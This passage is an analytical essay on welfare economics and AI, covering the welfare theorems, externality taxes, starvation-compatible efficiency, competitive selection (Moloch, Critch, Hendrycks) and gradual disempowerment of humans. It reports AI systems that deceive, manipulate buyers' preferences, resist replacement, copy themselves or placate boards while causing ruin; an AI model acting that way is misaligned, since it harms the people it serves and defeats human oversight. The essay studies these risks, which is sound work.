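The proof is short. Suppose that people are trading at prices $p$ and each person $i$ ends up with a bundle of goods $x_i$. Now suppose some other arrangement, $x'$, would make one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains can't have been able to afford the new bundle, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as the old one, because otherwise they could have bought something slightly better than it and stayed within their budgets. Adding up over everybody gives

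$$\sum_i p \cdot x'_i > \sum_i p \cdot x_i$$

But firms were already maximising profit, so the economy can't produce anything worth more at those prices. The better arrangement is therefore impossible.

The result depends on each of these assumptions. If a factory's smoke has no price, for instance, a bundle of goods can look affordable even though producing it harms the neighbours' health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) notes that the strict conditions never hold in practice. Laboratory experiments can test how far a market can depart from them and still come close to efficiency.

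Conversely, according to the second theorem, a competitive market can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome a society might prefer if the government first redistributes what people own. This requires a further assumption, convexity, which means roughly that people prefer mixtures of goods to extremes and that production has no large economies of scale. The theorem seems to separate fairness from efficiency, because a government can settle who gets what by redistributing wealth and then leave prices alone. People who want an economy to grow first and share the proceeds later rely on something like this separation.

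Even in the textbook version, the transfers must be lump sums that don't depend on anything people can change, because a tax on earnings gives people a reason to earn less. To set the right lump sums, a government would have to know a great deal about each person's abilities and needs, and Hayek thought it could not collect that kind of knowledge.

### Efficient outcomes in which people starve

Pareto efficiency is compatible with extreme poverty. This is easy to miss in standard versions of the theory, which assume that everyone could survive without trading. Coles and Hammond (1993) dropped that assumption in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* and modelled an economy of farmers, some of whom own no land.

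An invented example shows how the model works. A village has 100 people and 150 plots of land. Growing a sack of corn takes one plot and one week's work. Each person can work two weeks and needs one sack to survive. Fifty people own three plots each, and the other fifty own none. The land can use only 150 of the 200 weeks of work on offer, so workers undercut one another until two weeks' work earns one sack. At that wage, 25 of the landless find work and the other 25 starve. The village grows 150 sacks, 50 more than it needs to keep everyone alive, and each landowner eats two and a half.

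No market has failed in this village. The outcome is Pareto efficient because saving the 25 would take half a sack from each landowner, leaving them worse off. Coles and Hammond asked whether people die of poverty because real markets fall short of the ideal, which would strengthen the case for freer markets, or because of market forces themselves. Their model shows that market forces themselves can cause these deaths. It applies to anyone whose work sells for less than it costs to stay alive, whatever the reason.

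In the model, redistributing land or wealth can save everyone whenever there is enough food to go round. So can an equal payment to each person, funded by an income tax. Food subsidies save no additional people, probably because jobless workers will accept any wage they can live on, so wages fall when food gets cheaper.

Economists settled for such a weak standard partly because they gave up comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, recounts that earlier welfare economists added up people's satisfactions and looked for the largest total. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that comparisons between people had no scientific basis. That left the Pareto criterion, which applies only when nobody loses and so ignores how gains are distributed.

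Markets don't avoid comparing people, however, because they weigh wants by purchasing power. Let $u$ be the amount that a small purchase would add to someone's life, and $m$ the amount that one more dollar would add. The most that person will pay is roughly

$$v = \frac{u}{m}$$

Suppose a dose of medicine would add 1,000 units of welfare to a poor woman's life and 200 to a rich man's. If an extra dollar adds 10 units to her life and 1 to his, she will pay up to 100 dollars and he will pay up to 200, so he gets the medicine even though it would help her more. Robbins would have objected to comparing their welfare on one scale. But anyone who thinks the woman needs the medicine more is making such a comparison, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge human welfare without doing so.

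The problem extends beyond shops. In a working paper on law and economics, Glick and Lozada argue that every economic definition of an efficiency improvement favours the wealthy. Some do so because they depend on who already owns what, and others because they help people with political influence or the money to go to court quickly.

### An externality in numbers

Suppose five buyers value a good at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. Each unit costs $3 to make and does $4 of harm to outsiders, who have no say in the trade. Competition pushes the price down to $3, and the first four buyers each buy a unit. They gain $7, $5, $3 and $1, for a total of $16. The harm is also $16, so the net gain is zero. Banning the good would leave society as a whole no worse off, even though every buyer gains and the price accurately reflects the cost of production.

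The government adds a tax of 4 per unit, equal to the harm, which raises the price to 7. Only the buyers who value the good at 10 and 8 still buy it. Their units are worth 18 and cost 6 to make, the harm is 8, and the net gain is 4. No other number of sales gives a larger net gain, because the third unit is worth 6 and costs 7 once the harm is included.

The government needs only a rough estimate of the harm, because any tax between 3 and 5 leads to the same two sales. It doesn't need to know how much any buyer values the good. Buyers still decide based on that value, which only they know, but the tax makes the price reflect harm they would otherwise ignore.

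The outsiders might not need a government. They could pay the third and fourth buyers to stay out of the market, because those purchases are worth only 3 and 1 to the buyers and each does 4 of harm. The economist Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that when bargaining costs nothing, people can deal with externalities this way, whoever holds the rights initially. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bargaining is often very costly when it involves many people with different interests. For example, if the harm is a little extra smoke for each of a million people, nobody is likely to organise the offer.

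A higher net gain doesn't mean everyone gains. The tax cuts the buyers' surplus from 16 to 4 and brings the government 8. If the government gives that money to the outsiders, it covers their harm exactly, but if it spends the money elsewhere, the outsiders are still worse off than if nobody had traded. The values are also measured in money, so they depend partly on people's wealth. The buyer who would pay only 2 may need the good more than anyone, and the harm may look small only because the people who suffer it are poor.

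### Particular repairs and failing governments

An accelerationist can't cite the first theorem to defend a market that causes harm its prices don't include, because the theorem doesn't apply to such a market. A cautious writer who proves the harm has made a case for taxing it, but not for letting officials decide who gets the good. Other market failures need different remedies: competition law for market power, disclosure rules or liability for hidden faults, and redistribution for people who can't afford what they need.

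However, fixing one market failure can make things worse if another remains. Suppose a single seller controls the market in the example and has to charge everyone the same price. The most profitable choice is to sell two units at 8 each, which is also the best number of units for society. If the government breaks up the monopoly without taxing the harm, sales rise to four and the net gain disappears. If it imposes the tax but leaves the monopoly alone, sales fall to one.

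| | Units sold | Value minus production cost | Harm to outsiders | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, no tax | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Competition, tax of 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Single seller, no tax | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Single seller, tax of 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

So correcting one failure can make things worse while another remains, and whoever makes the repairs has to understand how the failures interact.

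Governments may also be unwilling to make the right repair. This is the central point of public choice theory, which James Buchanan and the "Virginia School" developed by assuming that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as buyers and sellers do. In the example, the tax costs the buyers 12 of surplus, so they have reason to lobby against it, while the outsiders may each suffer too little to bother. Lobbying can also produce taxes that reduce the net gain, for instance when firms that make a rival product campaign for them. If the true harm is only 1 per unit, the free market yields a net gain of 12, and a tax of 4 reduces it to 10.

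Even honest governments have trouble working out what the public wants. Sen describes an old puzzle in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third majority prefers C to A, so no option beats both of the others. Arrow proved a more general result, that no method of combining people's rankings can meet even a few mild conditions at once.

Proof of a market failure therefore isn't proof that a government would do better, and government failures don't show that the market is best left alone. The *Markets* article recommends comparing a reasonably good market with a reasonably good bureaucracy, not an ideal one. By that standard, the case is strong for taxing a large, measurable harm and weak for a plan that depends on officials knowing what thousands of people want.

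### When AI agents do the trading

AI agents might bring real markets closer to the markets that the theorems assume. In *Beyond the Sum*, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) describe markets as "smarter" than any participant and expect agents to make them even more efficient. Agents can work without rest, respond in milliseconds, and copy what one of them has learned to all the others. Both authors work for the company Fewsats, and they offer no measurements to support their forecast.

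If they are right, the gains would come mainly from better information and easier bargaining, and could be large. Agents might even make it practical for a million people to negotiate over smoke. But speed alone wouldn't feed the landless villagers or improve the outcome of the worked example, where fast agents would find the four willing buyers sooner but the net gain would still be zero.

AI agents could also break assumptions that economists seldom had to state. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the first welfare theorem for an economy with artificial general intelligence. The usual version assumes that people, not tools, make choices, and that the person who chooses is the one whose welfare is at stake. When an AI agent shops for its owner, the agent makes choices that affect the owner's welfare. It may have learned the owner's tastes from patchy feedback and so pursue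 something slightly different. The owner can then get the wrong goods even if markets clear.

Perrier puts a limit on the damage. Let $W(z)$ be the owner's welfare from a bundle $z$, and $U(z)$ the score the agent gives it. If the agent picks the affordable bundle with the highest score, then

$$W(z_{\text{best}}) - W(z_{\text{agent}}) \le 2\,\sup_z |U(z) - W(z)|$$

The factor of 2 appears because the agent may both overrate its own choice and underrate the best one. If its scores are never wrong by more than 5, the owner loses at most 10. This is reassuring about small errors if someone can measure scores and welfare on the same scale, which is the main difficulty. Perrier suggests addressing the problem through liability, audits and disclosure of how developers trained the agent.

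A firm that can change what people want raises a deeper difficulty. Suppose an AI salesman persuades the fifth buyer in the example to value the good at 6 instead of 2. He now buys it for 3, which gains him 3 by his new preferences but loses him 1 by his old ones, not counting the harm to outsiders. The first theorem takes preferences as given, so it provides no way to choose between the two measures. Critics of markets made the same complaint about advertising long before AI, and Perrier accepts that the problem is old and that AI would make it larger and more common.

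Perrier treats such persuasion as an externality and proposes a corrective price or regulation. But to set the price, someone has to decide which of the buyer's preferences count. Perrier thinks satisfying a want that someone else induced is worth less than satisfying one the person formed freely. That seems right for outright manipulation. It is harder to apply to ordinary life, where friends, parents and advertisers all shape what people want.

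AI systems might have interests that count. Perrier takes no position on whether any do, but shows that the answer changes which outcomes are efficient. Under the Pareto criterion, a change that hurts any party is not an improvement. Suppose that shutting down an idle data centre would give a town cheaper electricity at no cost to the owner. This is an improvement if the software inside is a tool, but not if it has interests in continuing to run. Economists need to know whose interests count before they can call any outcome efficient, so they can't settle that question by studying prices.

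### The second theorem with advanced AI

In a companion paper with the same main title, Perrier (2026) asks whether governments could still redistribute wealth and leave the rest to prices. The paper concerns economies in which at least one AI system's capabilities substantially exceed institutions' ability to check and respond to what it does. It lists seven conditions, of which the first is a version of the usual convexity assumption and the other six are mostly things earlier economists could take for granted.

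A government announces and pays its transfers before people trade, so people's preferences can change in between. Suppose it gives pensioners enough money to heat their homes, but an AI salesman persuades them to spend it on lottery tickets. The prices are right and the pensioners received the money, but the outcome is not the one the government planned. The theorem therefore requires that nobody can manipulate people's preferences in this interval without paying for the effect or breaking a rule. Perrier exempts changes that come from people's own learning or from public information.

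Perrier calls a right non-fungible if no quantity of goods would make up for losing it. For some people, the right to refuse constant surveillance might be non-fungible. If a society wants an outcome that includes such a right, cash transfers can't deliver it, so the law has to assign or protect the right directly.

Three more conditions concern AI systems that count as parties:

- The rule for deciding who counts must stay the same throughout.
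- If a system's choices depend so much on context that no single ranking explains them, there must be a stable rule for which of its preferences matter. Perrier calls this state "preference superposition" and presents it as a hypothesis.
- If systems can rewrite or copy themselves, prices or rules must cover that too. Otherwise a system could turn itself into a thousand claimants after the government had worked out the transfers.

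The last condition is verification, which means institutions must be able to tell the intended outcome from one that only looks like it in the market data. This may be the hardest condition to meet in the economies the paper describes, where some AI systems outpace the institutions that check them.

Perrier shows only that the conditions are necessary for the standard proof, which finds prices that separate what people would prefer from what the economy can produce. Another proof might work with fewer or weaker conditions. The paper is also purely theoretical and includes no estimate of how often or how badly any condition would fail, and a small failure might do little damage.

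Still, Perrier's argument weakens the idea that a society can let AI-run markets grow freely and compensate the losers afterwards. If Perrier is right, governments would need rules on persuasion, protected rights and working oversight in place before they could rely on the transfers.

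## The argument that competition selects against what people value

The welfare theorems describe trade among a fixed set of people with fixed preferences. Over longer periods, competition also affects which firms, habits and kinds of worker survive. Verdon and bayeslord welcome this selection because they expect it to produce larger and smarter civilisations. Several cautious writers think it will slowly remove anything people value that doesn't help anyone compete, even if no competitor wants that result.

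### Rats, minds and companies

The best-known version of this argument is Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Alexander collects cases of what he calls multipolar traps, in which each competitor must give up something they all value or lose to those that give it up.

One of his cases concerns rats on an island. The first arrivals have plenty of food, so they have time to make art. They breed until they number ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation starve. One sect gives up art to spend longer looking for food, and fewer of its members starve. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out. The survivors are no better fed than the rats were before they gave up art, because the island still supports only ten thousand.

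Alexander names four things that restrain such traps: spare resources, physical limits (even a cruel employer gets poor work from an exhausted labourer), the need to please customers and voters, and coordination, meaning enforceable agreements. He thinks technology will weaken the first three, because software can copy itself faster than resources grow, machines don't need sleep, and a firm that runs on robots has fewer workers to please.

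Bostrom had made a similar argument about minds in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He supposed that people could copy their minds into computers. Such a mind might replace its faculty for arithmetic or language with a better one from a supplier, as a firm hires outside accountants, and keep replacing parts until nothing conscious remained. In another scenario, the minds stay conscious, but those that spend time on humour, love, games or art are outcompeted by those that only work. The economy could be enormously productive in either case. Bostrom presented these as possibilities to guard against, but did not claim they were likely.

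Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* applies the argument to companies. It tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". In one, the "production web", companies that automate their management negotiate faster than those that don't. Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, and with manufacturers that can build almost anything, until together they are self-sufficient. Their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely placating them. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, the firms are too well defended, and too involved in meeting people's basic needs, for anyone to stop them. They use up resources that people need but machines don't,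 including farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

Other researchers objected that the story doesn't explain how the shareholders lose out. Competition may force a company to invest nearly everything it earns, but somebody still owns the investments. An automated manager that faithfully served the owners would let them draw on that wealth, or at least warn them that the air was running out. Critch answered that the owners would loosen their own control. At first the automated chief executive checks its plans with the board, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop asking. Every board wishes the others would keep checking, but a board that did so alone would fall behind its competitors. His critics replied that a manager that pleases its board from day to day while leading it to ruin is misaligned, and that the remedy is to build better managers.

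The critics seem right that pressure to produce doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. But better managers might not be enough, because systems that each obey their owners can still do harm together, like the software-run factories that pollute a shared river. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' software overbooks in response, and pricing software counts the false bookings as real demand. On a Friday evening, tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people can't eat out. This harm is mild, because diners would complain within hours and somebody would change the software. Critch's story depends on a harm that people notice too late or can't reverse.

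Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection. They vary, they pass on traits, and some variants spread more than others, because developers build many versions, base new ones on those that did well and abandon the rest. He expects competition between firms and between armies to favour systems that gain influence, deceive people when doing so is useful and resist replacement. Among animals, altruism often depends on kinship or on exchanging favours. Hendrycks doubts that either would protect humans, who aren't related to AI systems and might have little to offer them.

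The three conditions imply that some variants will spread, but which ones spread depends on who chooses between them. Wolves met these conditions too, and people bred some of them into dogs. As long as human buyers choose between AI systems, selection favours the systems they like. That is dangerous mainly where buyers can't judge what they are getting, for instance when a persuasive adviser outsells an honest one. Developers can also remove a bad trait from every copy of a model with one update, which breeders can't do with dogs. Hendrycks's argument becomes stronger if automated firms make more of these choices, because human preferences then affect the outcome only indirectly.

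### Losing share while getting richer

These arguments have a simple common core. Suppose a group earns a return $r$ on its capital each year. It spends a share $v$ of that return on things it values for their own sake, such as art, leisure or care for the old, and reinvests the rest. Its capital then grows at the rate

$$g = r(1 - v)$$

Take two groups that start equally rich and both earn 10 per cent. One reinvests everything, so it grows at 10 per cent a year. The other spends 20 per cent of its return on things it values, so it grows at 8 per cent. After $t$ years the second group's share of the total is

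$$s_t = \frac{1.08^t}{1.08^t + 1.10^t}$$

This comes to about 14 per cent after 100 years and 0.4 per cent after 300. The slower group falls behind without any attack or theft, for the same reason that slow-growing firms lose market share in the e/acc argument about variance.

But the slower group also gets much richer. After the first century, its capital has grown about 2,200-fold. If it could initially spend 2 of its 100 units of capital each year on the things it valued, it can now spend about 4,400 a year. Its members may resent the other group's wealth, but by most measures of human welfare they would be far better off than their ancestors. A shrinking share doesn't necessarily mean that people will suffer.

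The result also depends on $v$ staying the same as the group gets richer. If the group instead needs a fixed 2 units a year and reinvests everything else, its capital after $t$ years is $20 + 80 \times 1.1^t$, against the other group's $100 \times 1.1^t$, so its share never falls below about 44 per cent. Staying alive therefore reduces the group's share only slightly, and the steep loss comes from ambitions that grow with its wealth.

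### What turns a smaller share into harm

A smaller share does harm if both groups need something in fixed supply. Suppose they rent all the land, each in proportion to its wealth, and the slower group starts with half but needs 5 per cent to grow food. After about 160 years it can no longer rent enough land to feed itself, even though its capital has grown more than 200,000-fold. Its position is then much like that of the landless villagers in Coles and Hammond's model. If the group had owned enough farmland from the beginning and refused to sell, it could still feed itself.

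Refusing to sell works only if the other side can't take the land by force. After 300 years the faster group is nearly 250 times richer than the slower one. If it can turn that wealth into weapons, the slower group keeps its property only as long as the faster group allows it.

The faster group may not need weapons if it can change the law. A government that depends on fast-growing firms for its revenue might let them drain a river that people drink from. But weak people don't always lose their legal protection. Pensioners couldn't defend their homes by force, yet they keep their homes because courts enforce their rights and they can vote. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as machines replace people, doubt that such protection would last once people were no longer useful.

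Physical limits make these dangers more serious. An economy that grew at 10 per cent a year for 300 years would end up about 2.6 trillion times larger. Unless almost all of that growth required no extra land, energy or materials, both groups could not keep getting richer. Eventually one could gain only at the other's expense, and the share each already held might matter a great deal.

### Saving first and spending later

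People who care about more than growth could keep their half of the total by setting $v$ to zero, as the faster group does, and waiting to spend until there was nothing left to expand into. Someone who wants the distant future to be full of happy lives has as much reason to save now as someone who only wants to expand. Selection may even favour such people over most of their rivals, because patient people save more and so end up owning more.

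In the model, though, the savers would have to do without art and leisure for 300 years. Those who made the sacrifice wouldn't live to see the reward, and their descendants might not want it. Some savers will also care a little less than others about what the savings are for. They will be slower to start spending, so the group's wealth will gradually pass to people like them, and selection will continue inside the group that was trying to escape it.

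Waiting is less likely to help in Bostrom's scenario of minds that replace their own parts. A person who puts off buying a painting can still buy it later, but if unconscious minds work more cheaply, people who value consciousness would have to give it up to save money, and there may then be nobody left who wants it back. The owners might avoid this by staying conscious and leaving the work to unconscious machines. The calculation with fixed needs suggests that feeding a few billion people would cost a vast economy very little. But the plan works only if the machines keep serving their owners, and Critch and his critics disagreed about whether they would.

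### Values that help people compete

Some things people value also help them succeed. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the 2014 essay, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic and that niceness can win if people are, say, 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. A little unselfishness can matter because it makes people willing to reward good behaviour or punish bad behaviour even when doing so leaves them worse off. Alexander himself observes that students who shun cheats create a rule and a penalty without the school's help.

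The growth model can include this effect by letting spending on valued things raise the return. The slower group keeps up if spending 20 per cent of its return this way raises that return from 10 to 12.5 per cent, because the remaining 80 per cent of 12.5 is 10. Some firms might keep up by treating their workers well, if the workers then stay longer and need less supervision. Communities whose members trust one another can spend less on lawyers and locks.

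How much else survives competition depends on what it takes to win. In *Moloch*, another response to Alexander, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked whether winning requires doing well enough on every value or doing as well as possible on just one. A hospital that wants patients has to be reasonably safe, clean and affordable, so it can't abandon cleanliness to cut its prices. A trading firm that only has to be the fastest can give up almost anything else for speed.

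Competition is also usually weaker than on the rats' island. A firm with a patent or loyal customers can waste money or be generous for decades. Alexander grants that the present is a time of unusual plenty, in which people can make art and study philosophy without losing everything to rivals who don't, but his claim is about what happens when the plenty runs out.

A value that survives because it is useful may be lost when it stops being useful. Bostrom considered whether activities such as art and dancing evolved partly as hard-to-fake displays of ability. If minds could prove their abilities with less effort, these displays would become wasteful. Similarly, sellers are less likely to stay honest when customers can't detect lies. Experimenters have begun to test whether competition makes AI agents less honest.

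### Agreements and enforcement

People can also agree to stop competing in a particular way. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join, which made it less profitable to stay out, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the five leading naval powers, but the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw.

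Trivedi and colleagues give a reason to think agreements can have lasting effects. The same people with the same incentives can often settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, some much better than others. For example, once nearly every firm publishes honest accounts, investors may treat a refusal to publish as a sign of trouble, so each firm prefers to publish. A trap may be only one of the possible patterns, and a rule introduced early might prevent it. But they warn that developers can change AI systems in days, while laws and customs take months or years to adjust. People also stop following an arrangement once they consider it illegitimate.

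A coalition powerful enough to tax everyone could directly stop selection against some values. In the growth model, a 20 per cent tax on the faster group's return reduces its growth to 8 per cent, so each group keeps half of the total. The groups could still compete in other ways. Bostrom suggested that controlling evolution in the long run would require a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. That authority could be a world government, an AI system or a treaty with strong enforcement. Alexander hoped for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and can restrain competition.

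The main objection is that such control would have to cover everyone and last forever. The economist Robin Hanson raises it in *On Evolved Values* (2021), where he says the only solution he can see is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. This would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until that civilisation met aliens who had kept expanding. Hanson also thinks a civilisation that stopped changing might slowly decay, keeping its old values while losing influence. That concern applies much more to a ban on all change than to a tax on one kind of competition.

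The growth model shows how quickly a coalition would have to deal with a holdout. Suppose a holdout with 1 per cent of the world's wealth grows at 10 per cent a year while everyone else grows at 8 per cent. It would take about 250 years to match the rest, which leaves plenty of time to negotiate, impose sanctions or copy its methods. But if automation lets the holdout double its wealth every year, it catches up in less than eight years. The coalition therefore does not need to include everyone, provided it can find the holdouts and act before they outgrow it.

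Critch described how competition could escape notice. Within one of two rival powers, a business culture that gives slightly more weight to efficiency and slightly less to people gains influence. The change is too gradual for the leaders of either power to meet about it. By the time the second power feels threatened, the first depends too much on the new culture to suppress it, so the second encourages a similar culture of its own. In 2021 Critch gave a personal estimate, made without a model, of a 10 per cent or greater chance that a race of this general kind would cause human extinction this century, and about a 3 per cent chance that a single AI system or group would take over the world. His critics thought that a few large states could force a slowdown, and that their leaders would want to avoid extinction as much as they had wanted to avoid nuclear war.

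It is hard to make an agreement last forever, but a temporary collapse doesn't always ruin it. An agreement with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 5 per cent chance of lasting three centuries. If governments restore it ten years after a collapse, the slower group in the model will have lost only a few percentage points of its share. But if somebody uses those ten years to build weapons that nobody else can resist, restoring the agreement may be impossible.

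Alexander acknowledges that an authority that can prevent this everywhere could also abuse its power, and he describes the choice as a trade-off between failing to coordinate and risking tyranny. He has some sympathy for the argument that an absolute monarch stands outside all competition, but real monarchs have to keep the loyalty of generals and officials who compete for favour. An authority that only inspects and taxes needs less power than one that plans the economy. But the faster a holdout can grow, the more closely that authority has to watch everyone.

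## The argument that human welfare depends on human labour being needed

Competition has gone on for centuries without removing most of what people value, perhaps partly because the competitors needed people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so neither could treat people too badly for too long. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could end this need. As machines do more jobs better or more cheaply, people would gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

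### The six claims

The argument runs as follows.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems aligned. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thought.
3. If the systems depend less on people, both influences weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
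4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If many of them drift at once, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps in the end the ability to stay alive.

Most of the argument rests on the idea that being needed protects people. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

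Proponents of this argument point out that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP and that about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has stayed fairly steady for over a century. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn their living by supplying it, and she has the money mainly because she does useful work herself. Consumer spending also includes purchases that wages don't fund, however, such as a pensioner's coffee. The figures show that people do most of the buying and producing today, but not that households would stop buying if wages disappeared, because that depends on who would receive the income instead.

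The argument about states is partly historical. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxes. Their governments tend to be less accountable to citizens, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes won't necessarily stop answering to them. But Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything else, so it is a weak test of what would happen if machines did all the work.

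Ideas have also depended on people. A belief that ruined the community holding it usually died out with that community, which limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such a belief going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the reports became training data. A later model from a different company would reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and companies now usually train their models not to behave that way. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread through AI systems, but not that people would fail to stop it.

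### Why firms and governments would replace people

Like Critch, Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand decisions to AI because human approval slows them down, but they also describe other pressures. An expert takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, so investors will prefer businesses that can grow by copying. Hiring a person also brings social security contributions and rules on pay and safety, while software brings few comparable costs. A student who expects machines to translate contracts in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning to do it, and the resulting shortage of translators gives firms another reason to buy the machines.

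Governments compete with one another, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence and planning may fall behind one that doesn't. Automated officials would also appeal to rulers because, if they worked as intended, they wouldn't take bribes, build up their own followings or refuse orders on principle. Replacing soldiers and police officers with automated ones would remove an old check on power, because people can refuse to fire on a crowd.

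Wages depend on how cheaply machines can do the work. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do every economically valuable job. As computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing power that could replace the worker, and labour's share of GDP approaches zero. That share can shrink without wages falling, because output keeps growing while the number of workers doesn't. For example, a nurse's wage can stay near $80,000 a year if the computing power needed to replace her is worth that much, but it would fall to about $80 if that computing power were worth only $80.

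Economists often reply that comparative advantage will keep people employed. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because any hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend in court. In a 2026 essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit objects that this assumes the lawyer can't make copies of herself. An AI lawyer could start another copy to do the typing and pay only the cost of running it. The secretary might still find work, but at a wage that could be 10,000 times lower than today's minimum. His work may then be worth less than the time it takes to explain it to him. The objection depends on copies being cheap. If computing power stayed scarce, people could keep many of the jobs that machines were capable of doing.

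Wages might also rise before they fall. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, pay grows while some tasks still need people, then collapses shortly before machines can do everything. If the model is right, good wages early in automation are weak evidence about later wages.

### Losing influence and losing the means to live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as before or better, but they control less and less of what happens. For example, most economic activity might consist of machines building data centres for purposes unrelated to people. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is very rich.

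An invented example shows how one can turn into the other. An economy produces 100 units a year, and people who live by working receive 60 of them. Output then grows 100-fold, to 10,000 units, while the share that reaches these people from any source falls to 5 per cent. If their number stays the same, their income is multiplied by

$$\frac{100 \times 0.05}{0.60} \approx 8.3$$

They now receive 500 units instead of 60. They can buy far more of anything whose price has stayed the same, but they have much less influence over what the economy produces.

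Now suppose that land and energy become 100 times more expensive. With about 8.3 times their former income, people can buy only a twelfth as much of these as before. Whether they are in danger depends on how much they need. If the land and energy for food and heating used to cost 5 per cent of their income, or 3 units, they now cost 300 units, which leaves 200 for everything else. If they used to cost 10 per cent, or 6 units, they now cost 600, which is more than the whole income of 500.

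A rise of this size is quite possible for land. Its supply is fixed, so if landowners keep the same share of a growing economy's income, rents rise as fast as output. But machines can build more power stations, so the price of energy might rise much less unless growth ran into physical limits. Better farming could also reduce the land each person needs.

Even in the worse case, people are short by only 100 units, or 1 per cent of output, so a very small tax would raise enough to keep everyone alive. Their survival would depend on whether anyone with the power to levy that tax had a reason to do so.

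Relative disempowerment can also occur in culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In politics, a state run largely by machines could have less crime and better services while elections mattered less. Kulveit and colleagues consider even a comfortable form of relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward goals it chose. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go might accept it, but would still have a reason to worry, because people without influence would have little protection if their lives later got worse.

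### When one system is supposed to correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets, governments and voters can influence one another for any purpose. People usually expect governments to correct markets, and voters to correct governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both public opinion and the law.

Attempts to fix the problem can also shift it elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it solves the immediate problem, but citizens then rely on the government for food while it no longer needs them for revenue. If the state instead protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and hear, including about the state itself. Giving voters more direct control would limit officials' power, but would leave policy more exposed to whoever influences the voters.

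Culture might be the hardest to correct. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting, but may not notice a change in what they want, since they judge the change by their new wants. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a contented population could be either thriving or captured. Evidence about health, loneliness or what people choose after time away from AI companions would help tell the two apart.

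One system can also help correct another. The tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades, but many governments eventually taxed cigarettes and banned most cigarette advertising, and smoking declined. If economies, cultures and states start out fairly well aligned, each might help keep the others that way. Kulveit and colleagues expect the opposite because the same incentives to replace people would act on all of them at once. When doctors and voters defeated the tobacco lobby, employers, hospitals and governments still needed them.

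### Who would own the machines

People can lose their wages without losing their income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique whose author describes it as "very rough", points out that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from their own copies might push those wages down to what the systems cost to run. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people.

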